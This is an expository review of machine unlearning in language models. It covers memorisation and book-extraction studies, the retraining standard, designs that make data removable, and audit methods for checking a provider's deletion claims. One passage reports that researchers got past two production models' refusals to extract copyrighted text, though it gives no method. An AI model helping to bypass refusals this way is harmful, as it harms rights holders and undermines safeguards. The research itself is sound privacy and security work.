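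The probability of a passage is the product of 50 token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it, so it is normally tiny. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the product would be about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the product reached 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

On average, the models had memorised little. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised roughly 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the extractable passages covered less than 2 per cent of the text. But extractable passages covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. An auditor who sampled passages at random from the whole collection would have learned almost nothing about how much of either book the model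 had memorised.

The result also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers lengthened the prompts from 50 tokens to 800. To check that they were not mistaking predictable prose for memorised prose, they ran the same procedure on books published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold.

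Finally, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its output back in as the next prompt. Their program supplied a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Even if Meta had destroyed every file of the book it held, anyone with the weights could still have produced this copy.

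Companies usually add safeguards to the models they sell as a service. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request and reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book. But most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

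The other two models refused the plain request, but the researchers got past the refusals and extracted text from both, with much more success on one than the other. These models are now more than a year old, and the figures come from the most productive runs, but the experiment still shows that a refusal is poor evidence of deletion.

### Memorised text that nobody can extract

Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, allow for this by comparing passages from a model's training data with similar passages it cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from afterwards.

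When the model had to supply the next ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84 per cent, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, the completion rate was 0.74 per cent and the estimated false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent.

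The researchers then compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1 was trained. They found the highest probability that the model gave to any passage of the newer book's own prose, and counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than that. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*.

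Only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. For the least probable memorised passages, a 95 per cent chance of success would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. More than half of the book was therefore detectable in the weights but impractical to recover by sampling the model's answers alone.

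This test can establish that a model has memorised a passage, but a negative result is not evidence that the passage is absent from the weights, so the test can't be used to prove deletion. The weights may still encode the passage in a way that the chosen prompts do not bring out.

### Influence that leaves nothing to quote

A search for exact matches can also miss text that the model has memorised with small changes, such as a semicolon in place of a comma. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts such close variants as memorised.

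A training record can also influence a model that cannot reproduce any of the record's text. For example, a model might learn from a hospital's patient files that two drugs interact badly. Each file would then have contributed to the model's advice about those drugs.

One way to measure a record's influence on a model is counterfactual memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes it as the expected difference between a model's loss (a score of how badly it predicts a piece of text) on an example when that example was in the training data and its loss when the example was left out. A large difference means that the record influenced the model, even if the model never quotes it. Membership tests look for signs of such influence in a finished model.

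Guo and colleagues give an example in which the influence is easy to see. A model has one weight for each possible training record, all starting at zero. Training on a record moves its weight away from zero, and without the record the weight stays at zero. Suppose a developer tries to remove a record by shrinking its weight to 0.001. The altered model is extremely close to one trained without the record, and its answers barely differ. But anyone who finds 0.001 instead of zero knows that the record was in the training data, much as a blank in a search index shows that a record was once there.

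### The retraining standard

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data or a chosen capability. When the target is a training record, Guo and colleagues require that nobody be able to tell whether a model has unlearned the record or was never trained on it. They set this standard because it is not enough for the model to be close to one trained without the record.

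Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data, x the record to remove and A the training procedure. A(D) is then the original model, and A(D∖x) is a model trained without the record. Let M be the unlearning procedure, which receives the original model, the data and the record. M meets the retraining standard if, for every set S of possible models:

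P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ S) + δ

P(A(D∖x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and retraining without the record would produce a model in S 10 per cent of the time, then unlearning must produce one between about 9.0 and 11.2 per cent of the time.

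Both inequalities are necessary. The first prevents unlearning from often producing models that retraining would almost never produce, and the second prevents it from almost never producing models that retraining would often produce. Since S can be any set, the standard covers everything an observer could measure in the model, including its exact weights. The attempted removal that leaves a weight of 0.001 fails the standard because retraining always sets that weight to zero. The set of models where the weight is non-zero therefore has probability 0 under retraining and 1 under the attempted removal.

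Retraining from scratch without the record meets the standard perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, but repeating months of training for each request is rarely practical. A developer can instead limit the effect of every record during the original training, a condition known as differential privacy. Removing a record then requires no further work, but most models trained this way lose a significant amount of accuracy. Other unlearning methods are meant to take less computation than retraining and lose less accuracy than differential privacy.

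### How the standard compares with strongly secure deletion

Strongly secure deletion and the retraining standard both require what remains to be independent, or nearly independent, of the deleted record. Each can be met exactly, by rewriting the index or retraining the model respectively, but doing so takes too much work. The retraining standard is more tolerant because ε and δ allow the probabilities to differ by a bounded amount, while strongly secure deletion requires them to be equal.

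It also covers more than the words of a document. A model that merely refuses to recite a book fails it, because someone with the weights can compute the probability of a passage without having the model generate it.

The comparison is weaker when a model learns the same thing from several records. In a search index, an entry for document 3 can only have come from document 3, but a sentence a model produces may come from hundreds of records, and the retraining standard removes the influence only of the records someone has named. Archives have a milder version of this problem. A reply to a deleted email may quote it, but the reply is a separate record that a clerk can find and delete.

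Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when developers delete records and then retrain. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and checked the first 50 tokens of every training document. They listed each sequence whose last 25 tokens a model could complete from the first 25. The list for the model with 1.6 billion weights had 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of the listed sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word.

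The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Many were stock text, such as a genealogy site's template repeated with a different surname on each page. Developers of other models can expect to find the same kind of material. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a smaller model and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorised documents.

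Liu and colleagues reduced the problem with a stricter filter, which removed every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The new model completed only about 1 per cent of the list, and much of that was simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the stricter filter deleted roughly 31 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.05 per cent for the exact filter.

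Developers can also plant near-duplicates deliberately. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues made as many as 2,000 copies of a text that the models had not seen and replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones. After a little fine-tuning on the garbled copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original exactly. A developer could therefore delete a record, keep garbled versions of it and pass a search of the training data. If those versions count as remaining data, the model would even meet the retraining standard.

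Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that a near-duplicate counts as training data because the model has seen the content. They therefore reject a conclusion readers might draw from such results, that reproducing a text is weak evidence of having trained on it. Their view is reasonable for proving memorisation, but applying it to deletion requires deciding how similar another record must be before the request covers it. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) states the retraining standard for a set of records instead of one, so the mathematics can handle a broad request, but someone still has to choose the set.

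Deleting a record and all its near-duplicates may still not remove what the model learned from it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used it to check their method. The model could still reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very probably learned from other sources. A developer who perfectly removed Coates's book from a model would have to expect the same passages to remain.

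Facts are harder still to trace, because different records can state them in different words. A thousand news reports about one person's arrest may share little more than the name and the date. A model trained without one of those reports would fully meet the retraining standard for that report, but it would describe the arrest just as readily. If the person had requested the deletion to stop the model from repeating the story, the request would have failed.

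## Can a model be built so that one source's data can be removed later?

Plasmon's drive could shred a record because it could locate the sectors that held it. Ordinary training does not confine a record's influence to a known part of the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to decide in advance which part of a system each record can influence, so that a developer can later remove or rebuild only that part. Most of these designs have to be in place before training starts. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers cannot retrofit them to existing systems and would have to redesign the whole process of building a model.

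### Separate models for separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed sharded training for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. The developer splits the training records at random into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never share weights or updates. To classify a new input, the system runs every model and takes a majority vote.

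When a removal request arrives, the developer deletes the record from its shard and retrains only the model trained on that shard. The other models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. The result meets the retraining standard exactly, because sharded training without the record would have produced the same distribution of models.

Suppose a developer has a million records split evenly into 20 shards. One deletion means retraining on about 50,000 records, a twentieth of the data. Several random deletions will usually fall in different shards. The chance that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 after one deletion and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, after 50. On average, 50 deletions therefore affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18, shards.

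| Random deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

For N records, S shards and K requests handled as a batch, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of records to retrain on as N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K. The formula subtracts K because the deleted records are no longer in the training data. Handling the 50 requests one at a time would take more work, since 50 retrainings on a twentieth of the data each add up to two and a half full runs. Batching reduces that work, but the first person to ask has to wait for the batch to fill.

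Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). If a developer had to delete that many random records in a monthly batch, it would need about 68,000 shards to avoid retraining on more than half of its data. Search requests are only a rough guide to how many deletion requests an AI developer would get, but 20 shards would not be enough.

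A developer can save more time by dividing each shard into slices. Training starts with the first slice and adds the others one by one, saving a checkpoint before each addition. If the record to be deleted is in slice 30, retraining can resume from the checkpoint saved before that slice was added. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the later stages cover the most data and take the longest. The developer also has to destroy the checkpoints saved after slice 30 was added, since the record influenced them.

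With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removal was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy there fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but retraining a shard cannot remove anything from that starting model.

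Sharding is an even worse fit for large language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them for every answer. Random sharding would also scatter the near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found in training data across the models, so a request that named one copy would not remove the influence of the others.

### Replaying part of the training run

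A developer can also retrain from a checkpoint saved before the record was first used, which avoids splitting the model. Abdullah X did this in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) with language models of up to 2.8 billion weights. During the original run, the software logs the order of the records, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment. To delete a record, it loads the last checkpoint from before its first use, replaces the record with a dummy that has no effect, and repeats every later step as logged.

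The result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run that had ignored the record from the start. This is narrower than the retraining standard, because the comparison is with one particular run that had gaps where the deleted records had been. The exact match also depends on hardware that performs every calculation the same way each time. Abdullah X tested the method on only one graphics processor (GPU), but training a frontier model requires several at once.

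How much of the training run must be repeated depends on where the deleted records fall in it. If m deleted records are scattered at random, the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run, which is half for one record and 95 per cent for 20. When a random 5 per cent of the data was deleted, replaying the largest model's run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. When Abdullah X deleted 203 records from late in a smaller model's run, the software had to repeat only 41 per cent of the steps.

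### Removable expert modules

A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router selects which experts process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained them separately so that a data owner could contribute an expert and later withdraw it.

The method starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner receives a copy and adds a second expert to every layer. The owner freezes the public weights and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router on 50 billion tokens of private text. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the owners' experts work together when someone combines them, even though no owner has seen another's data. An owner can withdraw by having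 the expert and its router entry deleted, which requires no further training.

The researchers tested the design with seven sets of text, including news, computer code and mathematics, that stood in for private collections. The complete model had 37 billion weights.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
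| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

When the researchers removed only the news module, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Removing a module should also stop people from extracting its training data. With the mathematics module included, the researchers could extract 0.7 per cent of a sample of its training documents. They could extract 0.1 per cent from a public model that had not been trained on those documents, presumably because some of the text was predictable.

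The guarantee is strong because no other expert trained on the withdrawn data, but the router needs more care. An expert's router entry starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that this average reveals private information to anyone who receives it. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional last step that adjusts all the router entries together, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. After a withdrawal, the text chosen to resemble the withdrawn data would still slightly influence the remaining entries. Skipping the step avoids this influence and lowers the average score by only about one point, to 51.3.

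A module is easy to withdraw as a whole, but to delete one document from it, its owner has to train it again. A document among the trillion tokens the public model was trained on is as hard to remove as from any other model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) allows smaller modules, which might make it practical to divide the data more finely.

### A set of neurons for each source

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided the data much more finely. They trained a model with a billion weights on roughly 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable.

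A neuron is a small computing unit within a layer. In the relevant part of each layer, 500 common neurons are active for every article, and another 8,000 form a shared pool. The software uses an article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, always the same 100 for that article, and trains only those and the common neurons on it. Every other article makes conflicting adjustments to the common neurons, but there is far less interference with the chosen ones. Facts that appear in a single article therefore tend to be stored in the neurons chosen for it, and facts that appear in many articles in the common ones.

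The system unlearns an article by switching off that article's neurons and using those of the most similar article instead. The researchers compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Both models could recall facts that other articles also contained, but not facts found only in the removed article. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on web text and all seven *Harry Potter* books, then switched off the books' neurons. When they trained this model further on part of the books, it recovered the rest no faster than a model that had never seen the books learned it.

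These results are the closest that any of these designs has come to shredding one document in a language model, but switching neurons off leaves the information in the weights. Anyone with the weights and the software could switch the neurons on again, because the software derives each article's neurons from its title. This is application-level control, much like an index that marks a sector as deleted.

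A developer can make the removal permanent by setting the weights of the article's neurons to zero, but other articles use the same neurons. Each permanent removal would remove 1.25 per cent of the pool, so about half of it would be gone after 55 removals. Ghosal and colleagues tested switching neurons off, but not repeated permanent removal. They also note that the developer must define the sources before training, and that they have not worked out how to keep sources separable through the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

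### Facts in an external store

The most direct way to keep a record locatable, so that it can be deleted later, is to store it outside the model's weights. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on text with permissive licences. The model looks up legally riskier text in a searchable store when it generates an answer, and a publisher can opt out by having its text removed from the store.

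*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to individual facts. A helper model copies facts from the training text into a database, for example that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, and inserts a lookup command before each one in the text. The software does not score the main model on the facts themselves during training, so training does little to store them in the weights. The model learns to write the lookup command, and the database supplies the value at answer time. The developer can delete a fact by deleting its database entry.

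The database held 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, and the largest model had only 382 million weights. It scored 31.9 on a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that a later version of the design also forgets successfully when someone removes entries from its memory.

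A deleted fact can survive in the weights or in other database entries. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, distinguished these cases by asking about each deleted fact twice, once with database searches on and once with them off. They ran 12,228 such tests, each time deleting the entry and every equivalent entry under another name.

The model gave the deleted answer 0.11 per cent of the time with searches off. With searches on, the rate was 0.7 per cent for the original database and 13.6 per cent for databases that the researchers had filled with closely related entries. For instance, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States might leave another that gives Washington, D.C., as the seat of its government. Before the deletions, the model had correctly answered only about a third of the questions on the databases with related entries,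 so about two-fifths of its correct answers survived.

The low figure with searches off is only weak evidence about the weights, because the model had learned to look facts up. The design also covers only short facts that the helper model recognises, so everything else in the training text still shapes the weights as usual.

### Changing a finished model

Most deployed models have none of these features. Their developers can try approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights without repeating the original training. *Gradient ascent* reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. It can easily damage the whole model, so a refinement called negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the adjustments as the text becomes unlikely. Other methods disrupt the model's internal signals when the unwanted subject comes up, or try to find and edit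 the weights that store a fact.

None of these methods starts from a known address, so they can remove more than the target data. When Ghosal and colleagues used gradient ascent and NPO to remove a Wikipedia article from an ordinary model, the model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as the facts they wanted to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model can often infer a removed fact from related facts it retains. They therefore remove some of the supporting facts too, which goes further than a request to delete one record.

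The removed material can also return. In the *Harry Potter* experiment, fewer than ten steps of further training reversed NPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring removed content back. Ideally, this would not happen with a model retrained without that content.

Newer methods do better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the software adjusts the weights during unlearning. The researchers removed a tenth of a dataset from a model, then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the removed records to see whether the rest came back. With the new adjustment, a model unlearned with NPO stayed close to one trained only on the remaining data. This is good evidence that the method resists one attack using a limited amount of data, but it does not guarantee resistance to other attacks.

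*Position* (2026) argues that developers should describe such results by the guarantee the results provide. If a developer has shown only that a model no longer reveals some content under a particular test, the paper would call that non-disclosure, even when retraining a model for comparison is too expensive.

### What certified removal guarantees

Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a mathematical proof that the result satisfies chosen values of ε and δ. Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. These models have a single best set of weights for any training data, so it is possible to calculate roughly where that optimum moves when a record disappears:

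w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the original set of weights and w⁻ the corrected one. Δ measures how strongly the deleted record influenced the weights, and H is a table that describes how steeply the error on the remaining records curves around w*. The correction is exact for least-squares regression, the simplest kind of linear model. For other models it leaves a small error, which could still reveal something about the deleted record. The developer hides this error by adding a random term to the original training, so even this method needs preparation.

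The possible error grows with every removal, so the developer eventually has to retrain. The table H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) adds that a single correction of this kind isn't enough when there are many weights to estimate.

A neural network's error does not have a single lowest point, so its developer needs a different proof. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) first limit the size of the weights, then fine-tune the model on the remaining data, limiting each adjustment and adding random noise to it. Every noisy step makes it harder to tell whether the process started from the original model or from one trained without the deleted data. Once the two cases are hard enough to tell apart to satisfy the certificate,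 they use ordinary fine-tuning to recover accuracy lost in the process.

The certificate compares the result with a model that has gone through the same noisy process, not with one retrained from scratch. In the experiments ε was 1, which allows a given outcome to be up to about 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from δ. To reach 40 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, the method needed 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. The advantage was smaller at 50 per cent accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30.

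The networks in these tests had about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In another test, the researchers certified removal from a small network attached to a larger, fixed one trained only on public images. Koloskova and colleagues say very large models are harder because of the noise the proof requires. Their networks recovered quickly after the noisy phase, but *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that accuracy often drops sharply and that later fine-tuning cannot fully restore it. It proposes adding the noise to one block of weights at a time. Neither paper offers a practical certificate for a frontier language model, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

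### Building in a retention period

Retention periods are easier to plan for than deletion requests because the developer knows the dates in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues showed that grouping records by how likely people are to request their deletion reduces retraining, and expiry dates are a better basis for grouping than predictions. If 50 records expire on the same day and share a shard, the developer retrains one model instead of about 18. If everything in a shard or module expires together, the developer can delete the whole module and retrain nothing.

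A firm with a three-year retention period could in principle keep 36 monthly modules, adding one and deleting one each month. Shi and colleagues mention expiring data rights as a use for FlexOlmo, but their modules are divided by subject, not date. Text from March looks much like text from April, so the router would have little basis for choosing between monthly modules. Each module would also learn from only a small part of the data.

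With replay, the developer could leave the records that expire soonest until the end of training, then return to an earlier checkpoint when they expire. This stops working once new records arrive, because the developer has to train on them after the old ones and repeat that training when the old ones expire. An external store is simpler because each entry can have its own expiry date, but the operator must still look for related entries with later dates that reveal the same fact.

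Retraining an ordinary model on a schedule, using only unexpired data, does not fully enforce retention periods, because a record that is valid when training begins may expire while the model is in use. Suppose a developer replaces its model once a year, records arrive at a steady rate and each has a three-year retention period. Leaving training time aside, the developer can either let some records influence the model for up to a year after they expire or leave out the third of the unexpired data that will expire before the next replacement. More frequent retraining wastes less data but costs more.

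Published costs for frontier models are scarce. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* cites a 2023 estimate of several million dollars for the energy alone. Computing time can be estimated from FlexOlmo's public model, which took three days to train on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 37,000 chip-hours. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. A hypothetical model with 100 times as many weights and ten times as much text would therefore need about 37 million chip-hours, or five months on 10,000 H100s. A rich developer could then retrain yearly, but retraining monthly would require five clusters of that size running at once.

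The extra cost is much lower for a developer that already trains a new model from scratch every year. The developer mainly has to record where its data came from and when each item expires, filter out the expired items, and accept the loss of that data. It must also repeat any later fine-tuning, avoid training the new model on text written by the old one, and withdraw the old model on time. A model's weights don't stop working on an expiry date, so the schedule, like the one for Plasmon's discs, depends on the people and software that carry it out.

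## Can an outsider check that a model has unlearned data?

When a provider retrains its model with a record left out, everyone else has only its word that it did so, much as the owner of a drive has only the "success" message that follows an erase command. The data owner asks for the removal, and the provider, which trains and runs the model, carries it out. An auditor, who could be a regulator, a hired specialist or the data owner, then checks the result. According to *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the provider has reason to cheat because unlearning takes computing time and can make the model worse.

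How much an auditor can establish depends on their access to the model. Someone with an ordinary account can only send inputs and read the answers. A provider might also let the auditor observe the model's internal signals, hand over a log of the training run, or supply a mathematical proof that it followed an agreed procedure. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a model can pass one check and fail another, and warns that a provider could publish only the results that suit it. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the check in advance. The checks start from a list of records, or at least a category of them, so they do not directly cover a request to remove a capability.

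### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models usually predict their training records slightly better than similar records they have not seen. The auditor gives the model the record and measures its confidence in the correct answer. If the model has unlearned the record, that confidence should be no higher than for a similar unseen record.

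To interpret the result, the auditor has to know how confident the model would have been without the record. A demanding version of the test, called LiRA, estimates this by training comparison models, some with the record and some without. It then calculates a ratio:

Λ = P(observed confidence | record in the training data) ÷ P(observed confidence | record not in the training data)

If Λ is 20, the observed confidence is 20 times as likely from a model trained on the record as from one that was not. For a photograph that resembles thousands of others in the collection, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so Λ stays close to 1 whatever the provider did.

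Data owners are badly placed to run such a test. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* that owners would need data like the provider's and similar computing power. Some versions of the test also require detailed knowledge of the model. An honest provider that removes the record and retrains can still fail if a near-duplicate remains in the data.

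### Markers planted before training

Sommer and colleagues proposed planting the trace in advance to make it easier to find. Before handing over photographs, a user secretly chooses a small pattern of pixels and a category, adds the pattern to some of the photographs, and relabels those with the chosen category. A model trained on the photographs learns to assign that category to any image containing the pattern, and otherwise behaves normally.

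After requesting deletion, the user sends the model new photographs with the pattern. If the model still puts them in the chosen category, the provider has probably kept the data. To find out how often this happens by chance, the user can try a pattern that was never in the training data.

The test can lead a user to accuse an honest provider or clear a dishonest one. Suppose the pattern works 60 per cent of the time on a model trained with the user's data and 10 per cent of the time on one trained without it. A single query would be weak evidence, but the user could make 30 independent queries and accuse the provider if the pattern worked at least ten times. The user would then wrongly accuse an honest provider about 0.05 per cent of the time and wrongly clear a dishonest one about 0.09 per cent of the time.

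In experiments on four sets of images and one of news articles, both error rates were below 0.1 per cent with 30 queries when 5 per cent of users took part and each marked half of their data. But the user needs enough data to leave a trace and must be able to alter it before the provider receives it, and nobody can add a marker to a model that has already been trained. The user must also send the queries anonymously so that the provider cannot treat them specially.

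A provider can also look for markers. Sommer and colleagues tested markers against a standard defence and found that they worked less often, but still often enough for the verification test. *TruVRF* (2024), however, predicts that defences applied during training will stop markers from working. A user can detect this by trying the marker before requesting deletion. If it doesn't work then, its failure afterwards does not show that anything has changed.

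In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the deeper objection that the test shows only that the marked photographs have lost their influence. Retraining without any of the user's data removes the influence of both marked and ordinary photographs. Approximate unlearning may not, because the model's accuracy falls much faster on marked records than on ordinary ones. The marker can therefore stop working while the ordinary photographs still influence the model.

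Their alternative is to put a secret "seed" in each genuine record without changing the record's label. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the seed could be N white pixels. The user later trains a small detector to recognise the seed's influence in the model's outputs. If the seed is present, the detector should recognise it with a probability of at least 1 − c⁻ᴺ, where c is a constant greater than 1. If c were 2, ten pixels would make that probability at least 99.9 per cent. More pixels make the seed easier to detect but also easier for the provider to see.

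The seed links the test to the records the user wants removed, but it requires more cooperation from the provider. The provider has to train the model on an additional task, encoding each whole record, including the seed. Wang and colleagues assume the provider does this honestly and cheats only when asked to unlearn. That may be realistic for a company that later regrets a promise, but not for one that collected the data improperly.

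### Checking the model's internal representations

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested how well a model's answers reflect changes inside it. They considered requests to delete a whole class of data, such as every photograph of one person, and requests to delete selected samples. They found that a provider could pass output-based checks without changing the model's internal representations of the data in 97.0 per cent of class requests and 97.7 per cent of sample requests.

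These are averages over three sets of images and three checks. One check measured accuracy on the removed data, another was LiRA, and the third, TAPE, compared the model's answers before and after the supposed removal. Every combination of check and dataset accepted at least 94.2 per cent of the false claims. The checks use different statistics, but all depend on answers the provider controls, so a better statistic would not remove the weakness.

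Zhou and colleagues therefore examine an earlier stage of the computation. As a neural network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, and the final layer turns the last of these lists into an answer. Their verifier runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on the same records and compares the representations. It uses four measures:

- Activation route shift is the change in which units respond to a record, and in which respond most strongly.
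- Representation shift is the change in the direction of the whole list of numbers, treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.
- Neighbourhood persistence gap is the change in which reference records have the most similar representations. If a record has five nearest neighbours in each model and three are the same, the two sets contain seven different records altogether, and the gap is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.
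- Manifold rank drop measures whether a record has become less typical of its surroundings. The verifier ranks the record by its similarity to its nearest suitable neighbours, compared with how close reference records are to theirs. A fall from the 80th to the 30th percentile gives a score of 0.5.

Any further training changes a model's representations, so a large score does not prove unlearning. The verifier therefore examines retained controls, an equal number of records that the provider was not asked to remove. For sample requests, the controls come from the same categories as the removed records. For each measure, the verifier subtracts the controls' average score from the removed records' average score.

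To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the verifier shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times and recalculates all four differences each time. It expresses each observed difference in standard deviations of the shuffled results and uses the second largest of the four. The provider passes if this value exceeds a threshold set by the same calculation on the shuffled data. One unusual measurement is therefore not enough to pass, but an unlearning method does not have to affect all four measures.

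The verifier correctly accepted 98.9 per cent of genuine class removals and 94.9 per cent of genuine sample removals. These averages cover six methods, including full retraining, sharded training and four approximate methods. The results for sample requests show the difference from earlier checks:

| Check | What the auditor examines | Genuine removals accepted | Deceptive claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
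| Accuracy on removed records | Answers | 86% | 1% |
| LiRA | Answers | 87% | 4% |
| TAPE | Answers | 90% | 2% |
| TruVRF | Gradients, computed from the weights | 84% | 80% |
| Four measures with retained controls | Representations | 95% | 99.8% |

TruVRF measures how strongly the removed records would still change the weights in further training. It did much worse on requests to remove a whole class of data, where it rejected only 16 per cent of deceptive claims.

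Other experiments tested whether the verifier would accept other changes to the model as the requested unlearning. It rejected about 95 per cent of sample claims when the provider had continued training on all the data, and 94 per cent when the provider had unlearned the wrong records. When the provider had trained the model further on the records it was supposed to remove, the verifier still rejected 93 per cent. Without the retained controls, accuracy on sample requests fell from 95.7 to 77.4 per cent.

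Partial removal was harder to detect. When the provider removed only three-quarters of the requested data, the verifier accepted 84 per cent of class claims and 65 per cent of sample claims. A pass is therefore good evidence that the provider did something substantial to the right records, but weaker evidence that it removed all the requested data. The verifier also accepts most approximate removals, which may not meet the retraining standard.

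It rejects 5 per cent of genuine sample removals, which would matter in routine use. If an auditor used it on 1,000 sample-removal requests and 50 of the providers were cheating in the way Zhou and colleagues tested, it would catch nearly all 50 but also flag about 48 honest providers. The auditor would need further evidence before penalising anyone.

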